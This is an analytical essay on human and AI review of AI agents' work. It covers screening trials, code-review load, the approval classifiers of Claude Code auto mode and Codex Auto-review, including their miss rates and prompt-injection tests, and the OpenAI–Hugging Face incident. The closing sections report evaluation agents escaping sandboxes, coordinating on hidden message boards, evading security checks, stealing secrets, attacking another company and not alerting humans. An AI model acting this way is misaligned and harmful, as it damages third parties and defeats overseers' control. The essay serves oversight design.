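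The AI system directed radiologists' attention to the examinations most likely to show cancer. In the early results from 39,996 women, the 1.2% of examinations with the highest scores contained 56% of the cancers found with AI. The trial did not show whether a hospital could safely drop the human reader for low-risk images, because at least one radiologist read every image. A hospital might be tempted to do so because only one cancer was found per 5,000 low-risk examinations. The trial also tested the sorting, the scores and the marks together, so it did not show how much each contributed.

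Standard reading was also a weaker baseline than it sounds, because the second radiologist could see the first one's assessment. These were primed checks, like the nurses', so the trial compared AI-supported reading with two readers who were not independent. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a different design, used in another Swedish study, *ScreenTrustCAD*. Two radiologists read the images without seeing the AI's result, and examinations above a set risk score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged them. This design protects the independence of the human readers without reducing how much they read, and the researchers found it superior to conventional reading.

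An improved model may not catch more of what human reviewers miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version used in MASAI with a later one on Norwegian records. The later version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which the human readers had not caught, the share stayed at about 45%.

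For AI developers, the MASAI breast-screening trial is good evidence that an automated system can decide where a second human reader is needed, if the decision is narrow and the outcome eventually becomes known. Radiologists look for one disease, whose frequency they know, and a biopsy or cancer registry later shows whether they were right. Engineers who review an AI agent's work look for faults of any kind, including some nobody has thought of, and may never learn what they missed. The agents also change every few months. Unlike a tumour, an agent trained on its developer's review records might learn which changes get less attention.

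Even the mammography evidence has limits. Sixteen mostly experienced radiologists at one centre did all the reading. Lång and colleagues warned that if AI proved safe, readers might come to rely on it too much. A developer that copied the method would have to keep measuring how well its reviewers perform.

### Twice as much code

The best evidence on software comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, and merging it makes the change part of the product.

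The company reached the goal in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The company also had more developers, so its total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times the earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

He and colleagues then looked at how reviewers handled the pull requests. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Approvals without any comment stayed at about half. If we apply these shares to the growth in volume, the number of pull requests that drew a human comment rose by about two-thirds, and the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

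The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, both before and after the increase, while silent approvals roughly doubled. A reviewer who approves silently may have read the code carefully and found nothing to say. But reviewers with twice the work are unlikely to have read everything as carefully as before, especially as the typical pull request had grown from 35 changed lines to 61.

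Quality did not obviously suffer. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Much of the lost review may never have caught serious faults, or the harm may not be visible yet or may be of a kind these measures miss. He and colleagues say they cannot rule out defects, incidents or code that is slowly becoming harder to maintain. Counting undone changes would not have revealed the scoring flaw, because nobody knew there was anything to undo.

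Review also teaches people how the code works. If engineers leave a third of the changes unread, fewer people will be able to recognise a strange one later. This loss would not appear in the figures for some time.

The company studied was unusually keen on AI and paid for unlimited use of it, so other firms may change more slowly, though an AI developer could easily change more. Anthropic reports that its code per engineer has far more than doubled, and a careless approval there could affect how a model is trained. The researchers recommend that companies set targets for review as well as output, and decide in advance which changes can be approved without human review. The company they studied began approving some changes automatically only late in the study period, after human review had already declined.

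### When the law requires a human

Governments often respond to the risks of AI by requiring a person to supervise it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and argued that they have two flaws. People mostly cannot do the supervision the policies expect, and the policies let agencies adopt faulty or controversial algorithms and defend them by pointing to the human in charge. That person is also convenient to blame if something goes wrong.

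The experiments support Green's claim about what people can do, at least where someone has to overrule a confident machine with little time or information. Bad design may be to blame, since Berger and colleagues' results suggest that people do better with feedback, and the Swedish radiologists did well with a procedure built around their strengths. But the success of one well-designed review does not show that an untested one works. Green similarly wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the planned supervision works, before adopting the algorithm. Merely adding an approval button does not provide the kind of evidence that MASAI's researchers did.

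The European Union's AI Act takes a middle course. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or border control, so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system. The law also names automation bias and says that overseers should be able to remain aware of it, but awareness is a weak protection, given how the trained doctors performed.

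Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate. The requirement to verify separately is important because nurses at the children's hospital followed a two-person rule almost every time without making the check independent. To comply in substance, an authority would have to hide the first person's answer from the second.

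These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law that took effect in July, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as biometric identification and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 14 concerns systems in use, so it would not require a developer to have anyone read changes to its training code.

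### What a reviewer needs

A developer that voluntarily seeks real human review must start by giving reviewers the information they need. Reviewers need to see the original request and the code before any summary or verdict, and they need some way to test the change, such as running the grading program on answers they choose.

A reviewer's authority depends on being able to reject work in practice as well as having permission to. Lång and colleagues thought it important that radiologists had the final say on whom to call back, and partly attributed the unchanged rate of false alarms to this. An engineer with the same formal power may hardly dare to use it if every rejection delays a colleague and needs a written defence, while an approval needs nothing. Asking for a short reason for either decision would at least make the effort equal.

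Of the conditions for good review, feedback is the easiest for software companies to neglect, because reviewers rarely learn about the faults they approved. Planted faults can provide this feedback as well as measure the miss rate. If one change in 50 contains a harmless planted fault, and reviewers learn the same day whether they caught it, they get regular practice and stop expecting every change to be sound. The company must remove the planted faults before the changes take effect, and vary them enough that reviewers don't learn to look only for those.

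Reviewers also need enough time and a manageable caseload. Suppose a team of AI agents produces 400 changes a week, and five engineers can each review 20 of them properly. The developer can slow the agents to 100 changes a week, hire 15 more engineers, or accept that 300 changes will get no human review. If it asks the five engineers to approve all 400, they will sign off on all of them but probably review fewer than 100 properly.

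A developer that leaves some changes to an automated reviewer can still learn what it misses by having engineers examine a random sample of them. If the engineers check n changes and find no serious fault, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3/n of the changes have one. Showing that fewer than 1% are faulty therefore takes 300 clean checks, or 375 if the engineers miss one serious fault in five. If the team uses 30 of its 100 weekly reviews for this, 375 checks take about 12 weeks. By then the developer may have replaced the agent that wrote the changes, and would have to start again.

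## Replacing the human reviewer with an AI reviewer

People can review both a coding agent's finished code and the commands it runs. Companies have gone further in replacing human reviewers of commands than of code. An agent may ask to install a package, delete a folder or send data over the network. Until recently, the usual safeguard was a prompt that asked the user to approve or refuse each request.

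Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so a careful reviewer would approve most of them too. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval and only 3% of requests for a single permission, which suggests that they read the plans but approve the single requests without reading them. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

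Approval fatigue is the habit of accepting prompts without reading them because there are too many. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking permission, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or a deadline rather than growing trust, so a company should not treat many past approvals as evidence that the agent deserves more freedom.

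Something similar may happen to people who review finished code. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents on public projects. The reviewers approved 27.9% of the agents' pull requests in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments per review fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the period, so general leniency does not explain the change. Better agents might explain it, since companies updated the agents during the study. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality that could separate justified trust from inattention.

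### How Auto-review works

OpenAI released Auto-review for its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files, edit within a chosen folder and run local commands. It needs approval for anything else. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that constant approval requests made users less safe as well as slower. Some users switched to a mode with no sandbox restrictions. A sizable minority inside OpenAI let Codex run any command that began with the word "python", which covers almost anything a program can do.

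Auto-review keeps the sandbox but sends the request to a second AI agent instead of the user. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, this reviewer receives the exact request and a shortened record of the session. The record usually includes the user's messages, the first agent's visible updates, and the relevant commands with their results, but it leaves out the first agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can look up missing facts without changing anything, but rarely does.

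The reviewer then considers what the user wanted, where the action would run, what the security policy allows, and how much damage the action could cause. The policy requires it to block actions such as sending secrets to untrusted destinations, searching for passwords, or permanently destroying data. The reviewer can still allow a risky action if the user explicitly asked for it.

After a refusal, the first agent receives the reason and an instruction not to pursue the same result by another route. It must find a materially safer way or stop and ask the user. Three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews, end the agent's turn. The user can approve one retry of a refused action, but the reviewer checks the retry too and can refuse it again if the policy does not let users override that kind of decision.

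Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Codex carried out 9,280 of them within the sandbox, without review. Auto-review examined the other 720, approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Users therefore answered three prompts instead of 720. Other companies would get different ratios, depending on their work and how they set up the sandbox.

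Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests from March 2026, compared with 97% for Claude Code's users. The approval rate doesn't show how many requests it wrongly approved. To estimate that, OpenAI created synthetic examples of overeager behaviour, in which an agent goes further than the user wanted, and Auto-review caught 90.3% of them. It also caught 99.3% of prompt injection cases, in which someone plants instructions in material the agent reads. That figure falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. Auto-review mostly let these additional cases through because it judged them not serious enough to block, and the researchers often agreed.

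If all seven denials were correct and Auto-review catches 90.3% of real dangerous requests, then about 7.75 of the 720 requests were dangerous and Auto-review approved fewer than one of them. This rough estimate could be too high, because some of the denials were probably false alarms, or too low, because real dangers may be harder to recognise than synthetic ones.

Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review does not guarantee security, and that they found cases in their own testing where the reviewer could be misled. They also warn against relying on it to stop scheming, in which a model strategically hides its intentions. Such a model could make a dangerous request look harmless, or act inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not review actions. OpenAI would need other methods to catch it, such as monitoring its chain of thought.

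### A reviewer that ignores the agent's explanations

Anthropic's auto mode, introduced in March 2026, limits what its AI reviewer sees. Claude Code can search files and edit those in the user's project without review. Most other actions go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block them. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision. It also removes the results of earlier commands, where an outsider might have planted instructions.

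Limiting what the classifier can read is much like hiding the first nurse's answer from the second. The drawback is that if the agent tries to cancel a job, the classifier may be unable to tell whether the agent found the job's name in a list or invented it. But Anthropic found that the classifier did worse on overeager actions when it could read everything.

The classifier works in two stages. A quick first stage flags anything that might be dangerous, and a slower second stage reconsiders only those actions. Anthropic tested both on its employees' real commands, on 52 real overeager actions, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out:

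| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data-theft attempts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Unlike most second reviewers, this one increases misses, because it can only release actions that the first stage stopped. But it also cuts interruptions of ordinary actions from 850 to 40 per 10,000. The 17% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 52 actions, and a 95% interval would run from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

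Anthropic considered auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched off permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who approved every action carefully. Five months later, the company announced that auto mode would become the default on several plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, with exceptions for some automated and health-data uses.

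### People clicking through prompts

Anthropic's main evidence for the change was an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic also ran auto mode on the same commands. Its totals imply the following split:

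| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode caught 89% of the commands, and the testers caught 13.6%. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate did not change with session length.

The table also shows that keeping the human prompt as a second check would have stopped only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. By the formula for joint misses, the correlation between the testers' misses and auto mode's is only about 0.09, so the testers added little because they caught few commands overall.

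This comparison is with hurried human approval, which hardly meets the definition of human review used here. The testers had no codebase of their own to lose, so they may have cared less than an engineer would at work, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. The experiment is good evidence against asking people to approve a stream of routine commands, but it provides little evidence about how well an engineer would examine one important command with enough time and information.

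Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, and another AI model graded the harm. The auto mode figure could also be lower only because the safety systems flagged many harmless sessions in that mode.

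### Tests from outside

Anthropic paid for two of the outside tests. Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work, and Anthropic used the successful ones to improve the classifier. On a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the improved version caught about half of the attacks the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed these attacks to find weaknesses, so they do not represent ordinary use.

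Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even without auto mode, so the result mostly reflects the models' own resistance rather than the reviewer. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the success rate was 19.03% with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. Auto-review stopped about seven in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, well below its 99.3% on synthetic cases. OpenAI released a new version shortly before Anthropic published these results, so the current figures could differ.

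Zero successes in 720 attempts is also weaker evidence than it appears, because repeating one scenario ten times does not provide ten independent tests. If we count only the 72 scenarios, the data are compatible with a success rate of up to about 4% in similar ones. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, accepted that auto mode was better than constant prompts, but noted that it still allowed 11% of the dangerous commands and asked for more independent confirmation. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes how, later that month, an outside researcher got past auto mode in most of a handful of attempts.

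In April 2026, Ji, Li and colleagues had already published the first independent evaluation of auto mode, *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They used 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded that scope. More than a third of the actions that changed something never reached the classifier, because auto mode permits edits within the project. Among the 160 that did reach it, the classifier missed 70.3% of the excessive actions and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous tasks. A reviewer's miss rate depends on the cases used to test it, so a developer that quotes one should say which cases it used.

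Commands can be ambiguous, and an automated reviewer may lack the information to judge them. For example, the same command to clear old files can delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another. In *Shall We Approve?* (October 2026), Wu, Chen and colleagues tested a system called Caper, which runs each command in a sealed container and gives an AI reviewer a short report of what changed, so it doesn't have to guess. If the reviewer objects, Caper undoes the command.

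On 682 tasks with hidden dangers, harm occurred in 19.7% without any approval, 14.8% with auto mode and 6.7% with Caper. Wu and colleagues also built 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking tool destroyed files, each paired with a matching task whose tool was harmless. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks with auto mode and 7.8% with Caper. Caper's reviewer blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions when it saw only the conversation, but 1.0% when it also had the report. The extra evidence reduced both harm and needless blocks, which stricter instructions alone could not do.

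Wu and colleagues tested their own invention, partly on their own tasks, and didn't include an attacker who adapts to it. They ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the classifier and a Chinese model as the agent, so the comparison is informative about the design but doesn't measure the product Anthropic sells.

### Reviewing finished code

OpenAI has an AI system review every pull request in its internal repositories. Unlike Auto-review, this reviewer writes comments and leaves the decision to people. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5 Codex Update* reported that OpenAI recommended it as an additional reviewer, not a replacement for human review.

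Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they deliberately accepted more missed faults in return for fewer false alarms, because engineers ignore a noisy reviewer. They wanted comments that maximise:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a comment takes ten minutes to check and a false alarm wastes another 20. If the fault it reports would waste an hour, the comment is worthwhile only when it has more than a 37.5% chance of being right, but if the fault would waste 100 hours, a 0.5% chance is enough. A developer that uses the same threshold everywhere will therefore get too many comments on its internal website or far too few on its training code.

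The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely. A code change followed 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues interpret the similar rates as a sign that the reviewer still works on its own model's code. But these rates cover only the faults the reviewer mentioned, and the same underlying model wrote the code. When the researchers gave the reviewer less computing power, its ability to find known faults declined faster on Codex's code than on human-written code. They acknowledge they have no clean way to measure whether the model is learning to avoid its own checks.

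People have also begun to rely on the AI reviewer. In a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) described engineers treating its approval as verification. She recalled dismissing several of its comments on her own code, then discovering after an hour's work that it had been right. An engineer who needs an hour to judge one comment cannot check dozens a day, and will be tempted to accept both the reviewer's approvals and its criticisms without checking them.

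On GitHub, AI-written code is often reviewed by a product from the same company. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that when an AI system reviewed a pull request by GitHub's Copilot, the reviewer was another Copilot product 95.7% of the time. The same-company share was 54.1% for Codex and 0.5% for Claude Code. A different company's model may make somewhat different errors, but this helps only if the review takes place. In *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026), researchers tested a system that uses such a model and found that it could record a cancelled review as complete. They argue that a system should have to show that the reviewer received all the material and returned a usable answer.

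Judging whether code is correct seems harder for AI models than spotting a dangerous command. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked models whether finished code did what the request required, and the models were right 53% of the time. The researchers also had ten agents work through 280 chains of 20 requests, each building on the code from the one before. Nobody told the agents whether they had succeeded. On average they completed 51% of the chains, and requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often as those that started from sound code.

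When the experimenters told the agents that a request had failed and allowed one repair, the completion rate rose to 59%. The message came from hidden tests, so the improvement is not evidence that people judge code better than AI does. It is consistent with Wu and colleagues' result, because both improvements came from running something and looking at what happened. An AI reviewer that only rereads the author's work lacks this evidence, which is the most useful kind.

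### For and against the replacement

An AI reviewer is fast enough to check every request (Caper's median decision took 3.2 seconds), and it doesn't tire after 50 prompts. It is also easier to test than a person, because the developer can replay thousands of old cases after each change. Anthropic's testers showed that the human approval it replaces is often worth very little. These are strong arguments for automating routine permissions.

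An AI reviewer may share faults with the agent it checks. It also lacks an outside standpoint, a weakness that is harder to measure. Auto-review decides whether an action fits the user's request and OpenAI's policy. If a user asks an agent to delete the records of a failed safety test, and the policy permits deleting old records, the reviewer could approve the deletion. A human engineer might ask why anyone wanted the records deleted, and could raise the question with someone else.

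Automation also makes the problem of many hands worse, because nobody is accountable for an automated approval unless the company assigns someone. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which leaves users responsible for recognising which changes are high-stakes. A human approver might not prevent an accident, but the company could ask them what they had checked.

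### How many people it would take

At one minute each, the 720 requests in OpenAI's snapshot would take 12 hours to review. If an engineer can concentrate on reviews for six hours a day, every 10,000 actions would create a day's work for two engineers. Anthropic counted more than a billion agent decisions in August. If 7.2% of a billion decisions needed review, as in the snapshot, reviewing them at the same pace would take 1.2 million hours. Anthropic would need 10,000 people, each reviewing for 120 hours a month. The two companies count different things, so this estimate is rough, but no plausible correction would make it practical for people to review every request.

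People could check a sample of the approvals instead. By the 3/n rule for clean checks, showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% were wrong takes about 3,000. The exact calculation is:

(1 − 0.001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 2,995

Checking 3,000 approvals takes 50 hours at one minute each, or 500 hours at a more realistic ten minutes. The snapshot contains only 713 approvals, so the developer would need about 42,000 actions to collect 3,000. If the checkers find one error, they need about 4,700 checks in total to support the same claim. If they noticed only 13.6% of wrong approvals, as Anthropic's testers did, they would need about 22,000 checks with no errors found.

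The test is hard to pass even for a good reviewer. A reviewer that wrongly approved 0.1% of requests would get through 3,000 checks without an error only one time in 20, and one with a fifth of that error rate would still fail almost half the time. A developer should therefore decide beforehand what it will do after a single error, or it may be tempted to explain the error away.

Testing the AI reviewer with planted dangerous requests takes far fewer cases than checking its decisions at random. If about 1% of requests are dangerous, a reviewer that misses less than 10% of those will wrongly approve fewer than 0.1% of all requests. To demonstrate a miss rate below 10%, the developer needs only 29 planted cases with no misses. But this works only if the planted cases resemble real ones and the 1% estimate is right. Random checks are much slower, but they can reveal kinds of danger that nobody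 thought to plant.

### Where people can still decide

Companies can reduce the number of approval prompts before they replace human reviewers. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that a sandbox cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%, and notes that some agents ask for approval of a whole plan instead of each step. OpenAI similarly advises companies to adjust the sandbox if too many mundane actions need review. But *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated approval fatigue and found that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are those that matter.

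Suppose that, among the 720 requests, 20 could cause damage that nobody can undo. People decide those, check 30 randomly chosen approvals and hear appeals against all seven refusals. If each case takes ten minutes, the time compares as follows:

| Human task | Cases | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every request | 720 | 1 | 12 |
| Decide irreversible actions | 20 | 10 | 3.3 |
| Check random approvals | 30 | 10 | 5 |
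| Hear appeals against refusals | 7 | 10 | 1.2 |

The last three tasks together take 9.5 hours, less than a one-minute look at everything.

Reserving irreversible actions for people keeps them able to prevent the worst damage and makes someone responsible for each decision. But if an AI reviewer selects which actions people see, it can miss a dangerous one. Fixed rules are safer for the obvious cases, such as deleting backups, releasing a model or changing the program that grades its training. A sealed trial run like Caper's can make some other actions reversible, so that people have fewer to decide. It can't undo the leak of a password that has already been sent outside, which is why Wu and colleagues disconnected the container from the network.

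Random checks help the company keep track of how well the automated reviewer works, and they give engineers a reason to keep practising. They stop very little harm on their own. At 30 checks per 10,000 actions, the developer would need a million actions to reach 3,000 checks, so it makes sense to add more checks where a mistake would do serious harm and report them separately.

Appeals let people correct an overcautious reviewer and let users explain what it misunderstood. But an agent or user whose request is approved has no reason to appeal, so appeals reveal wrongful refusals but almost never wrongful approvals. If the company adjusts its reviewer based only on appeals, the reviewer will gradually become more lenient. Someone outside the project should hear appeals of serious refusals.

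People can keep setting policy without reading individual requests. Anthropic's choice between blocking 8.5% of ordinary actions and missing 17% of overeager ones was a judgment about how much inconvenience to accept to prevent an accident, which a classifier has no authority to make. OpenAI (2026) described in May how its administrators set limits on Codex that users cannot override. When Codex does something unusual, an AI system examines the records and passes its analysis to the human security team.

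People can also supervise without approving anything in advance. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users approved actions automatically more often than beginners, but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have learned when to pay attention. An interruption would come too late to stop a command that deletes a database in a second, so this kind of supervision suits long tasks whose steps the user can reverse.

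## From warning to decision: the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

To interrupt an AI agent, someone has to notice the problem and tell a person with the authority to stop the agent, and that person has to decide to do so. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff noticed more than once that agents were getting out of their test environment, but did not shut the tests down for good until the agents had broken into another company.

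That company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can exploit security flaws. It intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, cut off from the internet. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure the agents' full ability, and the agents also ran without Auto-review. Most of the agents involved used a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August.

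### Who knew, and who could act

The warnings, as OpenAI describes them, came in this order:

| Date in 2026 | Who knew what | Who could act | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet | OpenAI does not say | Any sign that the warning reached someone who could stop the work |
| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to ExploitGym agents and their message board | On-call staff, who advised that the evaluation need not stop | A rule on which behaviour requires a stop |
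| 5–7 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service | Responders, who took the service offline before evaluations resumed | Leaders' awareness of the message board |
| 8–13 July | Apparently nobody at OpenAI | Hugging Face, which locked the agents out on 13 July | Monitoring of the agents' reasoning |
| 19–20 July | Responders traced a new alert to ExploitGym, and then to the Hugging Face attack | Responders, who stopped the evaluation | A faster way to stop it |

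*OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, by Metz and Stone, reported that OpenAI knew in late May that its models were getting online. More precisely, one team knew. OpenAI does not say whom the team told, or whether it had the authority to stop anything. A team that sees a problem serves as a review layer only if it can stop the work or reach someone who can.

The delay also affected the model itself. OpenAI was training the research model while agents could use the message board and reach the internet. It later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing systems outside their task, and that in one training run this probing became more common over time. Acting in May might have kept some of that behaviour out of the model, whereas by July OpenAI could only limit what the model did.

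On 27 June the monitoring tool raised an alert, and the people who investigated it correctly identified both the evaluation and the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that on-call staff nonetheless decided that the evaluation could continue. OpenAI does not give their reasons. They may have decided this because an agent exploring a network during a hacking test looks much like an agent doing its job. They also seem not to have known that agents had taken administrator control of the internal service the day before, since responders found evidence of this only on 5 July.

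By then the agents had overloaded the service and made it unavailable. Responders took it offline that day, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running within hours. They repaired the security fault quickly and competently, but cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July and the agents had a new message board the next day. OpenAI's responders had identified the first board eight days before the repair. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about that board or understand why the agents' communication mattered.

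The last alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. Nobody had yet connected this activity with Hugging Face. OpenAI had contacted the company two days earlier as a customer worried about its own data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, stressed that OpenAI learned of the breach only about a week after it happened.

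### About 1,200 agents also knew

Two METR researchers and Redwood Research's chief scientist later studied the agents' records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board, of which about 700 took part in the attack. Among 533 that had been active on the board for some hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that alerted one. Some wrote that reporting wasn't their job, and others that they had no way to do it.

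One agent declined to take part, but its refusal stopped only its own work. The agents also reviewed one another's plans, but this checking among similar agents prevented a minor offence and did not stop the main one. When one agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, another vetoed the idea as manipulative, and the first dropped it. The agent that objected was apparently the same one that had found Hugging Face credentials and shared them with the rest.

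A reviewer could also have checked the tasks before the evaluation began. Of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's version of ExploitGym, 198 had never been solved by any model, and ExploitGym's creators estimated that 30–40% of them might be impossible. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses "difficult tasks without a safe exit". Removing such tasks, or letting an agent report that a task seems impossible, would have taken away much of the reason to cheat.

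### Four steps between a fault and a stop

To stop a dangerous evaluation, a company has to detect the problem, get the warning to someone with authority, have that person decide to stop, and then actually stop it. If each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, the chance of stopping in time is:

P(stopped) = P(detected) × P(escalated) × P(decision to stop) × P(stop works)

If the four probabilities are 95%, 90%, 50% and 95%, the company stops about 41% of dangerous evaluations. A monitor that detects 99% would raise this to only 42%, while a rule that increases the chance of a decision to stop from 50% to 90% would raise it to 73%. A better monitor would not have helped in May, when the warning may have failed at escalation, or on 27 June, when it failed at the decision.

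It is easy to judge the on-call staff unfairly, because this alert became famous only after the attack. Suppose one such alert in 200 precedes a serious breach. Someone who always lets the evaluation continue will be right 199 times out of 200. But if a pause costs $50,000 and a breach costs $20 million, continuing has an expected cost of $100,000, so pausing is still the better policy. OpenAI doesn't say how many similar alerts it received, how many evaluations it stopped, or how many alerts turned out to be harmless. Without those figures, this one incident cannot show how often OpenAI's responders get such decisions wrong, or whether other developers would do better.

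### The monitor that was not running

OpenAI already used AI monitors to read the chains of thought of its internal coding agents, but had paid less attention to research such as these evaluations. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, citing Reuters, said models under evaluation ran on a separate system that OpenAI did not monitor by default, and that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data.

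OpenAI has since expanded the monitoring. It claims that the current system would have caught the early activity in July and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The company did not publish the test behind this estimate or the number of false alarms the system raises.

The claim is plausible because the agents made their plans plain. Wijk and colleagues found frequent reasoning about evading automated security checks, but only rare and weak signs of trying to avoid detection by people. A monitor that could read this reasoning would have found many things to flag. However, OpenAI revised the system after the incident, when its designers knew what to look for. A fairer test would use incidents the designers had never seen, for the same reason that a safety test should not be used in training.

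More warning might not have changed the outcome either. The June alert reached people two weeks before the breach, and they let the evaluation continue. A page on 9 July would have helped only if whoever answered it had decided differently.

OpenAI makes a similar claim about Auto-review, which in preliminary experiments would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested. Auto-review would protect more directly than paging someone, because it can block an action without waiting for a person to wake up. But this claim also relies on hindsight, and OpenAI would have to keep Auto-review running even during tests of what a model can do without safeguards.

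### Thirty minutes to decide

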